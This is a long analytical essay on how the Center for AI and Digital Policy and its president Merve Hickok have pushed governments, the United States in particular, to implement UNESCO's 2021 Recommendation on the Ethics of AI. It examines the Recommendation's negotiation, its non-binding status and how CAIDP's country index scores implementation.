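# Merve Hickok and CAIDP's advocacy for carrying out the UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics

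## The 2021 Recommendation and the organisation that took it up

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding international text on how governments should use and regulate AI. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021. Since then, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) has pressed governments to carry it out. Marc Rotenberg founded CAIDP, a non-profit research and education body, in Washington, DC, in 2020, and Merve Hickok is its president.

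CAIDP wants governments to endorse the Recommendation formally, for example by voting to adopt it, and to implement it through laws, institutions or programmes. Endorsement came easily, with 193 member states adopting the text by acclamation, without a counted vote, according to UNESCO (2023). They included China and the United Kingdom, as Computer Weekly noted in *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2022). They also included countries known to use AI and other technologies for surveillance, often of minorities and dissidents, as Inter Press Service reported in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*.

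Acclamation by such different governments is poor evidence of what any one of them will do at home. CAIDP's researchers drew the same conclusion in a passage on its event page *UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2024), writing that endorsement alone "is not sufficient to determine a country's AI practices". Hickok had made a broader version of the point to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), she argued that policy makers around the world had already made clear the need for fairness, accountability and transparency, and that "The challenge ahead is implementation."

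### How governments wrote the text

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, ordered a draft of the Recommendation in November 2019. In March 2020 the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and produced a first version by May. A public consultation that summer drew more than 800 online responses, over 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 more in workshops, and generated more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text in response and finished UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) in September.

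Governments then took over the text. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments, and delegates met online for a week in April 2021 and another in June. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) lists 102 member states as attending, a little over half the number that adopted the text in November. The United States and the Holy See took part as observers because neither was a member of UNESCO. The United States was still not a member in November, so it did not endorse the text at its adoption. This was awkward for CAIDP, which does much of its lobbying in Washington.

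The April session covered so little of the draft that the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, convened informal consultations before the delegates met again. They went through more than 300 amendments over 12 days and more than 40 hours. Much of the argument was about how firm the language should be. Russia proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to the paragraph that recommends the text to member states. Several delegations thought the phrase unnecessary in a non-binding document but accepted it, and it remains in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which delegates approved on 25 June.

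The same non-binding status also helped to keep strong language in the text, apparently because governments were willing to accept demanding wording they would not have to obey. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation, but a large majority refused, partly because a non-binding text would not affect national law. Delegates also agreed not to weaken the wording on the role of business too much, pointing to the voluntary clause they had just inserted.

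The adopted version, which UNESCO published as the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), differs from the experts' draft on several points relevant to later advocacy.

| Point | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Application by states (operative paragraph 2) | No mention of voluntary application | "on a voluntary basis" |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance (paragraph 26) | No mention | AI systems "should not be used" for either |
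| Final human decision (paragraph 26) | For life-and-death decisions | Also where the impact is irreversible or hard to reverse |
| Notice of automated decisions (paragraph 38) | People "have the right to be aware" | People "should be fully informed" |
| Local customs and human rights (paragraph 65) | Respect for customs and religious traditions | Customs count, but with regard to the "precedence and universality of human rights" |
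| UNESCO's reporting on national policies (paragraph 131(d)) | Includes "a comparative index" | No index |

The changes strengthened the language on human rights in some places and weakened it in others. In June, Iran and Russia tried to delete the reference to the precedence of human rights, but the other delegations kept it. Delegates deliberately removed the language of rights from the text on automated decisions because some governments did not want to add to the list in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, though the delegates continued to call privacy a right.

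The missing index matters most for CAIDP's later work. The experts had imagined that UNESCO itself would publish an index comparing countries. In June 2021, Russia complained that the section on monitoring overemphasised evaluation, which it thought was outside UNESCO's role. Many delegations disagreed and the section survived, but without the index, so public comparison of governments was left to others.

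### What the text contains

The Recommendation lists four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more specific, including proportionality, privacy, transparency, accountability and human oversight. Eleven policy areas then set out what member states should do in fields including data policy, gender, education and health. Paragraph 48 describes the main action as putting "effective measures" in place, such as policy frameworks, and getting companies, universities and civil society to adhere to them.

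The Recommendation's wording is firmest on human rights. Under paragraph 13, respect for dignity and for rights "as established by international law" is essential throughout the life cycle of an AI system, from research to disassembly. Paragraph 16 is stronger, stating that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected, protected and promoted" and that governments, companies and civil society "must respect human rights instruments and frameworks". For states, these requirements largely restate existing obligations under treaties and other international law, and under paragraph 141 the Recommendation cannot be interpreted as replacing or altering those obligations.

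Paragraphs 35 and 36 cover human oversight. Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system can always be assigned to a person or an existing legal entity. Paragraph 36 lets people hand over control in limited contexts, but "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". As a general rule, decisions over life and death "should not be ceded to AI systems". Paragraph 68 recommends that AI systems have no legal personality, so that responsibility cannot be shifted to them. Japan entered a reservation because it wanted to keep the question open.

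Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the negotiations, found the oversight language too weak. It argued in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) that the text should require human determination wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. That requirement would have covered many ordinary decisions about welfare, credit or policing. Paragraph 26 partly meets this demand by calling for a final human decision where the impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse".

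CAIDP has most prominently quoted the last sentence of paragraph 26: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring commonly means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them better or worse accordingly. The paragraph doesn't define either practice. It also makes no exceptions, even for national security, which is unusually blunt for a text that so many governments approved. The drafters used "should not" for social scoring and mass surveillance, although a few lines earlier they had written that the use of an AI method "must not violate or abuse human rights".

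### What a state owes after adoption

Under UNESCO's constitution, the General Conference adopts conventions by a two-thirds majority and recommendations by a simple majority. Article IV.4, as reproduced in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), requires every member to submit both to its "competent authorities", the bodies with power to act on them at home, within a year of the session's close. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so governments had until late November 2022 to submit the Recommendation.

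In its original wording, Article VIII of UNESCO's constitution also requires members to report periodically on "the action taken upon the recommendations and conventions" (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand). The General Conference receives and considers these reports. Compulsory reporting on voluntary texts is normal practice at UNESCO. For example, an evaluation by UNESCO (2024) describes three recommendations on culture on which every member state must report, although none of them is legally binding.

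Neither duty requires a government to carry out the Recommendation. A government could put it before its parliament, change nothing, report that to UNESCO, and still meet its obligations under UNESCO's constitution. It decides for itself whether to legislate, set up a regulator or switch off a surveillance system. *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still describes the arrangement as "voluntary implementation".

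Under the monitoring chapter, member states evaluate their own policies "according to their specific conditions", and under paragraph 134 they "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an observatory. UNESCO offers help to "interested Member States", including the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire for assessing how ready a country is. Delegates added the word "interested" to the experts' draft in 2021. When Russia asked for assessments to be available only on request, others replied that the added word already met the concern.

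In November 2021, journalists asked what would become of the non-binding Recommendation. Inter Press Service reported that UNESCO officials answered that member states knew the world "needs" such an agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. Azoulay promised to ask governments to report regularly on their progress. The Recommendation also left room for outside pressure. Paragraph 139 reserves the mandate to promote and protect for governments and intergovernmental bodies, but adds that "civil society will be an important actor to advocate for the public sector's interests".

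### CAIDP and Merve Hickok

CAIDP's stated goals include monitoring how countries implement the Recommendation and the non-binding OECD AI Principles of 2019, and supporting new legal frameworks such as the Council of Europe's AI convention. It trains students and professionals in AI policy, advises governments, and publishes a yearly report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (the CAIDP Index), that rates and ranks countries. It obtained tax-exempt status as a US charity on 20 December 2021, four weeks after UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. Its named donors are individuals and foundations.

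Before turning to AI ethics, Hickok was a senior leader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, responsible for recruitment technologies internationally. In her March 2023 testimony, she said she left because such tools can open up jobs but can also turn applicants away on grounds that have "nothing to do with the roles or their capabilities". As she researched the problem, she found similar barriers in loans, tenant screening, health services and education. She went on to found AIethicist.org and teach at the University of Michigan's School of Information.

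Hickok's titles at CAIDP have changed several times. She was Chairwoman and Research Director when she testified in 2023, and President and Research Director by April 2024. In 2026 she is President, a board member and, on the staff, Policy Director. Rotenberg is Executive Director. The two often write together, and CAIDP publishes a good deal without a named author, so the organisation's statements are not necessarily hers.

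CAIDP also works for UNESCO. Hickok told Congress in 2023 that it advised the agency, along with the OECD, the European Union and the Council of Europe. In *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, an excerpt from the 2026 edition of the CAIDP Index, CAIDP describes helping with a UNESCO project to train the officials who supervise AI systems. The project reached more than 700 civil servants in 12 EU countries in 2025 and produced a toolkit for supervisors. CAIDP also helped with a UNESCO course on AI literacy for civil servants. One of the course's funders, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, is a CAIDP donor too.

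Through these ties, CAIDP knows how officials use the Recommendation, which few outside critics do. The ties also make it hard for CAIDP to judge the Recommendation's worth neutrally, because its own standing rises with the Recommendation's. Its descriptions are therefore worth checking for accuracy, and the passage on surveillance provides a way to do so.

### "Banned" or "should not"

On 21 February 2022 CAIDP announced a new edition of its index, covering 50 countries. A Social Science Research Council catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index* (2022), preserves the release. CAIDP began its list of policy highlights for 2021 by writing that the "UNESCO AI Recommendation banned social scoring and mass surveillance".

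The United Nations (2021) used the word "ban" before CAIDP did, writing in its announcement of the adoption that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" both uses. The South China Morning Post, in *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, also reported a ban and quoted Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of the text, on how invasive these technologies are. Global Partners Digital had been more careful a few months earlier, when it welcomed the same sentence as one that "calls for their prohibition".

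That is the better reading, because only a body with the power to forbid something can ban it, and UNESCO's General Conference has no such power over its members' police forces or ministries. It adopted advice, worded in the conditional, for states to apply voluntarily. CAIDP could reply that the sentence allows no exceptions, and that under paragraph 57 public authorities should assess their AI systems and "prohibit" any whose adoption would breach the state's human rights obligations. That is a fair account of what a government would do if it took the Recommendation seriously, but not of anything that happened in November 2021.

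The shorthand is forgivable in a press release, particularly when the UN had used it first, but it is harder to excuse in the 2026 edition of the CAIDP Index. That edition still lists "Banning social scoring and mass surveillance" among the Recommendation's key achievements and repeats that the text "explicitly bans" them, then a few paragraphs later quotes the actual sentence, which uses "should not". Both passages are CAIDP's institutional prose. Hickok did not make this claim in her 2023 testimony, where she said only that almost two hundred countries had endorsed the Recommendation.

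The Recommendation says that AI systems "should not" be used for mass surveillance but does not ban the practice, so CAIDP cannot accuse a government that engages in it of breaking a rule in the Recommendation. It can cite existing human rights law, where that applies, and point out the difference between what the government supported in Paris and what it does at home. To get a prohibition, CAIDP has to persuade each country to pass its own law.

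## How the Recommendation became a score for countries, 2022 to 2024

CAIDP puts pressure on governments mainly through a public ranking. UNESCO had no index of its own, but CAIDP had been grading countries on other international texts since December 2020 and could grade them on the Recommendation too.

### An index older than the Recommendation

Rotenberg edited the first edition, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), when the organisation was part of the Michael Dukakis Institute in Boston. Hickok was one of 23 people on the research team. The team used 12 questions to assess 30 countries: the 25 largest economies plus Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore.

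In the preface, Rotenberg traced the idea to *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey of privacy law that began as a couple of dozen stapled pages and grew to more than 1,100 pages by its last edition in 2006. He also wrote, "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much," a distinction on which CAIDP later based its UNESCO questions. He hoped that others would look more closely at the gap between what governments say and what they do, and that this would help narrow it.

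Four of CAIDP's 12 questions asked whether a country had endorsed, and whether it was implementing, the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two others concerned texts that governments had no formal way to endorse. One was the Universal Guidelines for AI, which scientific societies and other organisations supported in 2018. The other was the Social Contract for the Age of AI, a statement of aims from the Boston Global Forum, an affiliate of the Dukakis Institute. No country got full marks on either question. The Recommendation was a better basis for a question because governments had negotiated and adopted it themselves.

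### From a mention to a metric

CAIDP released the second edition of its index three months after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. On the release page, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2022), CAIDP wrote that the edition "acknowledges the significance" of the Recommendation. An announcement on the Boston Global Forum's website, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index 2021* (2022), lists the Recommendation, the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the norms behind the index.

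Hickok presented the findings at the launch. Her statement in the announcement was about regulation in general. She saw "reasons for optimism and reasons for concern", citing global support for strong rules and growing threats to fundamental rights. Rotenberg said a central aim was to see whether countries were "fulfilling their commitments for trustworthy AI". Neither statement mentioned UNESCO.

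CAIDP made implementation of the Recommendation a metric in April 2023. The executive summary of its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) lists the growth from 50 countries to 75 and the new metric as the first two changes. The seventh of CAIDP's eight recommendations to governments was "Countries must begin implementation of the UNESCO AI Recommendation".

"Must" goes further than UNESCO's text, which leaves application to each state, but CAIDP words all its recommendations this way. In the eighth, CAIDP called for a comprehensive, legally binding convention on AI, so it did not regard the UNESCO Recommendation as enough on its own. In the fifth, it told countries to stop using facial recognition for mass surveillance. CAIDP had made the same demand in 2020, almost a year before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation's sentence against mass surveillance, so on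 this issue the Recommendation gave international backing to a position CAIDP already held.

The 2023 summary also kept a finding from the first edition, that "only the OECD/G20 Principles have significantly shaped" what national governments do. If that was still true, the Recommendation had not yet changed much. CAIDP had added the metric when there was little implementation to measure.

For the 2024 edition, which covered 80 countries, CAIDP promised "more granularity" in assessing implementation. The release page, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2024), includes praise from UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos, who wrote that the agency was "proud to partner with CAIDP".

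| Edition published | Countries | Contributors | Place of the Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 30 | A research team of 23 | None, as UNESCO's members had not yet adopted it |
| February 2022 | 50 | More than 100, in almost 40 countries | One of the norms behind the index |
| April 2023 | 75 | About 200, in about 60 countries | Implementation becomes a metric |
| April 2024 | 80 | More than 500, in almost 90 countries | CAIDP assesses implementation in more detail |

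CAIDP named these editions after the year they covered, so the "2022" edition was published in 2023. CAIDP switched to the year of publication with *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025).

CAIDP has been clearer about when implementation started to count than about endorsement. Its 2023 list of changes includes only implementation. In April 2024, CAIDP wrote that it rates countries partly on their support for the Recommendation and partly on their implementation of it, and that each year its researchers answer two questions:

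- Has the country endorsed the Recommendation?
- Is the country implementing it?

"Each year" cannot include 2020, and CAIDP mentioned no new metric when it announced the 2022 edition. So by CAIDP's account, implementation has counted toward countries' scores since 2023, and both questions counted by 2024.

### Working out a score

In the first edition, CAIDP gave one point for a "yes", half a point for a "partly" and none for a "no". Researchers could also answer "unclear", which earned no points but left room for a higher score if evidence turned up. All 12 metrics had equal weight, so the maximum score was 12. CAIDP sorted the countries into five tiers according to how the totals were distributed, with Tier III in the middle. CAIDP's interactive map, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, shows that the 2023 edition kept 12 metrics and the answers "yes", "partly" and "no".

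Indonesia's score in the 2020 edition shows how the answers add up.

| Metric | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the OECD AI Principles | Yes | 1 |
| Implementing the OECD AI Principles | Partly | 0.5 |
| Endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Yes | 1 |
| Implementing the Universal Declaration | Partly | 0.5 |
| Meaningful public participation in AI policy | Yes | 1 |
| Policy documents readily available | Yes | 1 |
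| Independent oversight of AI | No | 0 |
| Goals such as fairness and accountability in national policy | Partly | 0.5 |
| Legal right to algorithmic transparency | No | 0 |
| Supports the Universal Guidelines for AI | No | 0 |
| Supports the Social Contract for AI | No | 0 |
| Data protection agency sponsored two international resolutions on AI | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5.5 (Tier IV)** |

The 2020 edition had no UNESCO questions, so their effect on this score is hypothetical. If CAIDP had asked them instead of the questions on the Universal Guidelines and the Social Contract, and had answered "yes" on endorsement and "partly" on implementation, Indonesia would have scored 7.0, within that year's Tier III range of 6.0 to 7.5. But almost every other country would have gained the same point for endorsement, and the tier boundaries would have risen too, so only the half point for implementation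 would have helped Indonesia overtake other countries.

Each UNESCO question is worth at most a twelfth of the total. A government that endorsed the Recommendation and then ignored it could in principle still score 11 out of 12. But half a point can change the tier of a country near a boundary.

Errors in the 2020 tables show how little separated one tier from the next. Russia's four "yes" and four "partly" answers add up to 6.0, but CAIDP printed 5.0 and placed Russia in Tier IV. Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, with 6.0 each, were in Tier III. Either Russia's total or one of its answers must be wrong. Italy's printed total is half a point below the sum of its answers, and Poland and Turkey each have one score in the grid and another in the ranking. Volunteers had put the edition together in a few months, and CAIDP reviewed its older scores for the next two editions, so these errors are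 not evidence against the later tables.

### What CAIDP accepted as implementation

On 18 April 2024, two weeks after releasing that year's edition, CAIDP held an hour-long event in Washington and online about the Recommendation. On the event page, CAIDP explained how it judges implementation. The page includes Hickok's biography, but CAIDP gives the explanation as an organisation, using "we" throughout.

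The researchers started with what CAIDP calls the 2022 UNESCO AI Needs Assessment Survey in Africa and with UNESCO documents on planned partnerships with governments. They then looked for government pledges to implement the Recommendation and early announcements of how governments would carry it out and monitor it. Next, they consulted documents from regional organisations, news articles and reports by non-governmental organisations.

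Sibal and Neupane's *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* is weak evidence for this purpose. Its catalogue entry dates it to 2021, the year the Recommendation was adopted, not 2022. In the survey, UNESCO describes its consultations as "leading to a process" that would produce the Recommendation. Governments' answers about their needs can show where they started, but not what they did with a text that was still being prepared. The survey also covers only Africa.

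CAIDP gave credit to some countries whose practice matched the Recommendation even though they had never cited it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether people have the protections the Recommendation describes, since a data protection law works just as well if its drafters didn't know about UNESCO. But the credit is not evidence that the Recommendation influenced those governments. A country may also get credit for the same law more than once, because the index has separate metrics for algorithmic transparency and independent oversight.

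A "partly" meant partial implementation. CAIDP also gave a "yes" to a few countries for their leading role in "the development and implementation" of the Recommendation. It had scored the OECD AI Principles similarly. In 2020, it gave no country a "yes" for implementing them because it judged that none had done so fully. In 2023, it gave top scores to Canada, France, Japan and Korea, which it called central to developing and implementing the principles. Canada, Japan and Korea were also among the four countries at the top of the overall ranking that year, according to CAIDP's press release, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023).

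Helping to write a text is evidence of a country's diplomatic effort, but it is weak evidence of how the country's police or welfare offices use AI. A reader who sees "yes" beside "Is the country implementing the UNESCO Recommendation?" will probably assume the answer reflects how those offices use it. CAIDP would have made the answer easier to interpret by recording leadership separately.

### How much the two questions can tell

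Almost every country in the index can get a "yes" on endorsement, so the question raises the totals but leaves the order almost unchanged. The same was true of the question about the Universal Declaration in 2020, when 29 of the 30 countries got a "yes" and Saudi Arabia got a "partly".

The few exceptions may reflect membership more than policy. In 2020, China received a full point for endorsing the OECD AI Principles because it belongs to the G20, which had adopted a version of them. Taiwan, which belongs to neither the G20 nor the OECD, received no points. It is not a member of UNESCO either, so a question about endorsing a UNESCO text puts it at the same disadvantage, however carefully it regulates AI.

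CAIDP accepts that endorsement is not enough, so it also asks about implementation. That answers the objection only if the two questions measure different things. A pledge to implement the Recommendation is closer to a second endorsement than to implementation, and an announcement of a future monitoring body is still a statement of intent. A government could do well on both questions by making such statements, without changing how it uses AI.

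CAIDP had already faced this difficulty with its OECD questions. In 2020, it gave 29 of the 30 countries, including China, Germany, Russia and Rwanda, a "partly" for implementing the OECD AI Principles, and gave Kazakhstan a "no". CAIDP admitted that there was "far more information about what governments intend to do than what they have done". It urged governments to set up independent agencies to publish annual progress reports, which would have given later editions better evidence.

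CAIDP was just as open about the UNESCO question, writing that UNESCO had begun to track implementation but that this reporting was "in its infancy" and not yet available, and that information was often hard to find. It planned to identify national projects from UNESCO's future reports. This was a fair description of the evidence, although UNESCO had published a tool for collecting more, its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the year before. In *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, CAIDP's Yoder and Randolph (2025) later counted completed assessments as progress in implementation.

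CAIDP's answers were rough and less reliable because evidence was scarce. A "no" may mean that a government did nothing, or that researchers found no record of what it did. In 2020, the team could read 12 languages and preferred sources in English, which put countries that publish mainly in other languages at a disadvantage. The much larger group behind the 2024 edition probably reduced that problem, but it could not find records that governments had never published.

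Most of the praise CAIDP relies on comes from people connected to the index. In *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022), Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, commended the index for comparing AI strategies "on the books" with practice "on the ground". Dixon had contributed to the edition she praised and the one before it. Wonki Min and Oreste Pollicino, the two academics who endorsed the 2023 edition on CAIDP's website, had both been on the 2020 research team. Ramos was responsible for the Recommendation. They all know the subject well, but none was an outside reviewer of the scoring.

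The other metrics make up for some of these weaknesses. From 2023, CAIDP judged whether a country had implemented the Universal Declaration by whether Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political freedom, classed it as free, partly free or not free. A repressive government could therefore promise UNESCO a great deal and still lose a point for its human rights record. The total is thus a better guide to a country than the UNESCO answers alone, but the correction comes from Freedom House's research, not from anything CAIDP found out about the Recommendation.

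## The case put to Washington, 2022 to 2026

CAIDP could score any government on the Recommendation, but it could hardly accuse the United States of breaking a promise to UNESCO. The United States left the agency in 2018, attended the 2021 negotiations as an observer, and rejoined in 2023. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again.

CAIDP asked federal bodies to implement the Recommendation at least twice, in March and July 2023. In their main statements on US AI policy between 2022 and early 2026, CAIDP, Hickok and Rotenberg never asked the United States to join UNESCO or to stay in it.

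### Appeals to a non-member

Rotenberg and Hickok, then president and research director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, published an article in August 2022 for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute. They argued that the United States still had no national AI strategy, while China and the European Union were moving towards comprehensive rules. They credited the United States with a leading role in the OECD AI Principles, but wrote that it "was out of the loop" when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. They called the Recommendation the most comprehensive framework for global AI policy and praised it for covering newer issues such as climate and gender equity.

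They advised the government to move forward with the AI Bill of Rights, a set of protections against harmful automated systems that the White House science office had proposed in 2021. They thought the proposal had stalled. (The White House published a blueprint for it in October 2022.) They did not ask the government to rejoin UNESCO or to follow the Recommendation from outside.

The first request came on 3 March 2023, in a letter from CAIDP (2023) to the National AI Advisory Committee, which was preparing a report to the President. Rotenberg, Hickok and Wonki Min, a CAIDP board member, signed it. They grouped their requests under five headings:

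- President Biden's proposals for AI legislation
- the AI Bill of Rights
- the OECD AI Principles
- overdue rules on how federal agencies use AI
- CAIDP's standard recommendations to all countries

"Implement the UNESCO AI Recommendation" is the seventh of eight items under the last heading. CAIDP urged the committee to include all eight in its report and wrote that the United States had "made progress on several of these goals", but didn't say which. It also didn't explain why the United States should carry out the Recommendation while outside UNESCO.

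CAIDP had a much easier argument for the OECD AI Principles, because the United States had already endorsed them. It could ask the government to keep its word, which it said would bring US policy into line with that of other democracies. In its closing summary, CAIDP repeated the OECD request and left out UNESCO.

Five days later Hickok testified to the House subcommittee. Her written statement, in her name alone, has one sentence on the subject: "Almost two hundred countries have endorsed the UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics." Under the heading "The Picture Outside of the United States", she offered this as evidence of wide support for trustworthy AI. She did not mention that the United States was outside UNESCO and so was not one of those countries, though a reader who already knew this could find a hint of it in the heading.

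The omission left her argument incomplete. Congress might have asked why the United States had not adopted a text that nearly every other government had, and what it should do about that. Hickok asked instead for more hearings, the delayed rules for federal agencies, and legislation on algorithmic transparency and bias. She also called a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu for an agency to study these issues "a good starting point".

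Hickok's warning that "neither allies nor adversaries are clear" about US aims in AI policy also appears in her 2022 article with Rotenberg, so even testimony in her own name doesn't reliably show which ideas were hers.

Hickok did not mention UNESCO in her oral statement, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in AI* (2023). Citing the Recommendation, which China had adopted and Europe supported, might not have helped her with this audience. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told members that the United States needed to win against China, and described AI built on Chinese values as "chilling". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said it drove him "crazy" when Europeans lectured Americans about AI. Schmidt replied that Europe would "lead in regulation and, therefore, not lead in anything else".

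### The return of 2023

Rivalry with China was, however, an argument for rejoining UNESCO. Zhuang reported in *Eye on AI as US-China rivalry enters new frontier with Unesco policymaking* that the Biden administration applied on 8 June 2023 and that UNESCO's members approved the application by 132 votes to 10, with China, Russia and Iran among those against. Observers expected the United States to push back against China's efforts to shape UNESCO's policies on emerging technologies. One said that the United States had a strong interest in blocking China's attempts to set global AI standards.

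In that report, observers, not the US government, made the link to AI rules. Officials did worry that China might be filling the gap the United States had left, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*. The administration thought a seat was worth paying more than $600 million in dues for the years of absence.

CAIDP made its most direct request about the Recommendation on 7 July 2023, shortly after the vote, when the White House science office was collecting comments for a national AI strategy. The fourth recommendation in CAIDP's *OSTP RFI* was to implement the AI Bill of Rights, the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation. This time CAIDP was addressing the United States specifically, and it listed the Recommendation with a text the White House had written and another it had endorsed.

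CAIDP also called for a prohibition on mass facial surveillance, predictive policing and emotion recognition. The Recommendation's sentence against mass surveillance would have supported the first, but CAIDP did not cite it in its published key points. CAIDP also did not consistently prioritize the Recommendation. When advising others on what to send to the science office, it listed four of its own recommendations for the US strategy (federal legislation, the AI Bill of Rights, the OECD AI Principles and the Council of Europe's AI Treaty) but did not include UNESCO.

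### The months before the withdrawal

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of US membership of UNESCO, and the White House received the report in May, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). On 15 March, during the review, CAIDP wrote to the White House science office, which had asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, including on international collaboration. CAIDP therefore had both a reason and an opportunity to argue that the US should stay in UNESCO.

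The ten key points in CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* mention neither UNESCO nor the OECD AI Principles. The only international agreement CAIDP named was the AI Treaty, which it asked the government to ratify.

CAIDP had clearly adjusted its language for the new administration. It called the treaty the "US-sponsored AI Convention for freedom, human rights, and the rule of law", although the official title includes "democracy" but not "freedom". It also wrote of American leadership, American values and "human flourishing", a phrase the science office had used to describe the aims of Trump's AI policy. The Recommendation would have been hard to promote in these terms, so CAIDP may have left it out for tactical reasons. But it thereby missed a good opportunity to tell the White House why membership mattered for AI.

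CAIDP lists more than 20 other submissions to federal bodies between 2021 and 2025, on subjects from housing and elections to the power consumption of data centres. No title refers to UNESCO, but this proves little, since the title of the March 2023 letter doesn't either. CAIDP's public campaigns are better evidence of its priorities. It has campaigned for the AI Treaty, a ban on facial surveillance and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights, but its list includes no campaign for US membership of UNESCO.

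### Leaving again

The U.S. State Department (2025) announced on 22 July 2025 that the United States would withdraw from UNESCO. It accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and of focusing too much on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda" at odds with an America First foreign policy. It also objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member state. The United States remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

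The stated reasons for the US withdrawal from UNESCO did not include AI. The objection to Palestine's membership long predated the dispute over AI policy. Cottiero and Haggard (2025), in *Here We Go Again*, traced it to UNESCO's 2011 decision to admit Palestine and noted that both Democratic and Republican administrations had shared it. The United States had also left UNESCO before, under President Reagan in 1984 and during Trump's first term (UN News, 2025). A better case for the Recommendation would probably not have changed the decision.

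In 2022 CAIDP's leaders, Rotenberg and Hickok, praised the Recommendation's attention to climate and gender equity. That attention may have counted against it in Washington. The State Department did not say which causes it considered divisive, but these two are plausible candidates.

Critics of the withdrawal brought up AI. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China would "celebrate our empty seat at the UNESCO table" as it sought an advantage in AI, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Observers had made the same argument about China when the United States returned to UNESCO.

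On 16 February 2026, nearly seven months after the United States announced it would leave UNESCO, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticised the decision in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’*. They wrote it for the public, not for a US official or committee. They argued that by leaving, the United States had moved away from an approach to AI that most other governments support. They did not ask it to reverse the decision, though it still had more than ten months to do so.

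They also wrote that the Recommendation had influenced legislation, procurement rules and education strategies around the world, but they gave no examples. Their account of earlier US leadership also weakens the connection they drew between UNESCO and AI governance. They praised the first Trump administration for working with allies on the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD adopted in 2019. The United States had left UNESCO the year before, and leaving had not stopped it from helping to write international AI principles elsewhere.

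### The US rating in 2026

The 2026 CAIDP Index, which covers 90 countries, places the United States in Tier III, the middle of five tiers. Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, called this "a significant downgrade" but did not give the earlier tier. In his slides for a talk in Toronto on 11 May, he attributed the downgrade to withdrawal from international AI commitments, the cancellation of Biden's executive order on AI, and a retreat from global leadership.

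Rotenberg's list of changes since 2025 included the replacement of "democratic values" with "AI dominance", the end of federal AI safety research programmes, and withdrawal from 66 international organisations. He did not name UNESCO. Leaving UNESCO would not necessarily lower the US score directly, because his list of the 12 metrics includes implementing the Recommendation but not endorsing it. The metrics list is not entirely reliable, since it includes public participation twice.

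Hickok and Rotenberg had written in February that they had seen no sharper reversal in a national AI strategy in over five years of publishing the index. A middling rating, one tier above China, India and Russia, is compatible with that, since a country can fall quickly from a high position. State laws may also have helped the US rating, as Whitford (2026) suggested in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*. If so, the country is getting credit for laws the White House has been trying to override. CAIDP has opposed that effort, including in a letter to the National Association of Attorneys General in May 2025.

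### The government's case against common rules

The Trump administration's main objection to AI regulation is that it slows American companies. When the science office invited comments on the Action Plan, it said Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate" by imposing burdensome requirements. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, said the plan aimed to sustain American dominance in AI and keep unnecessary burdens off private companies.

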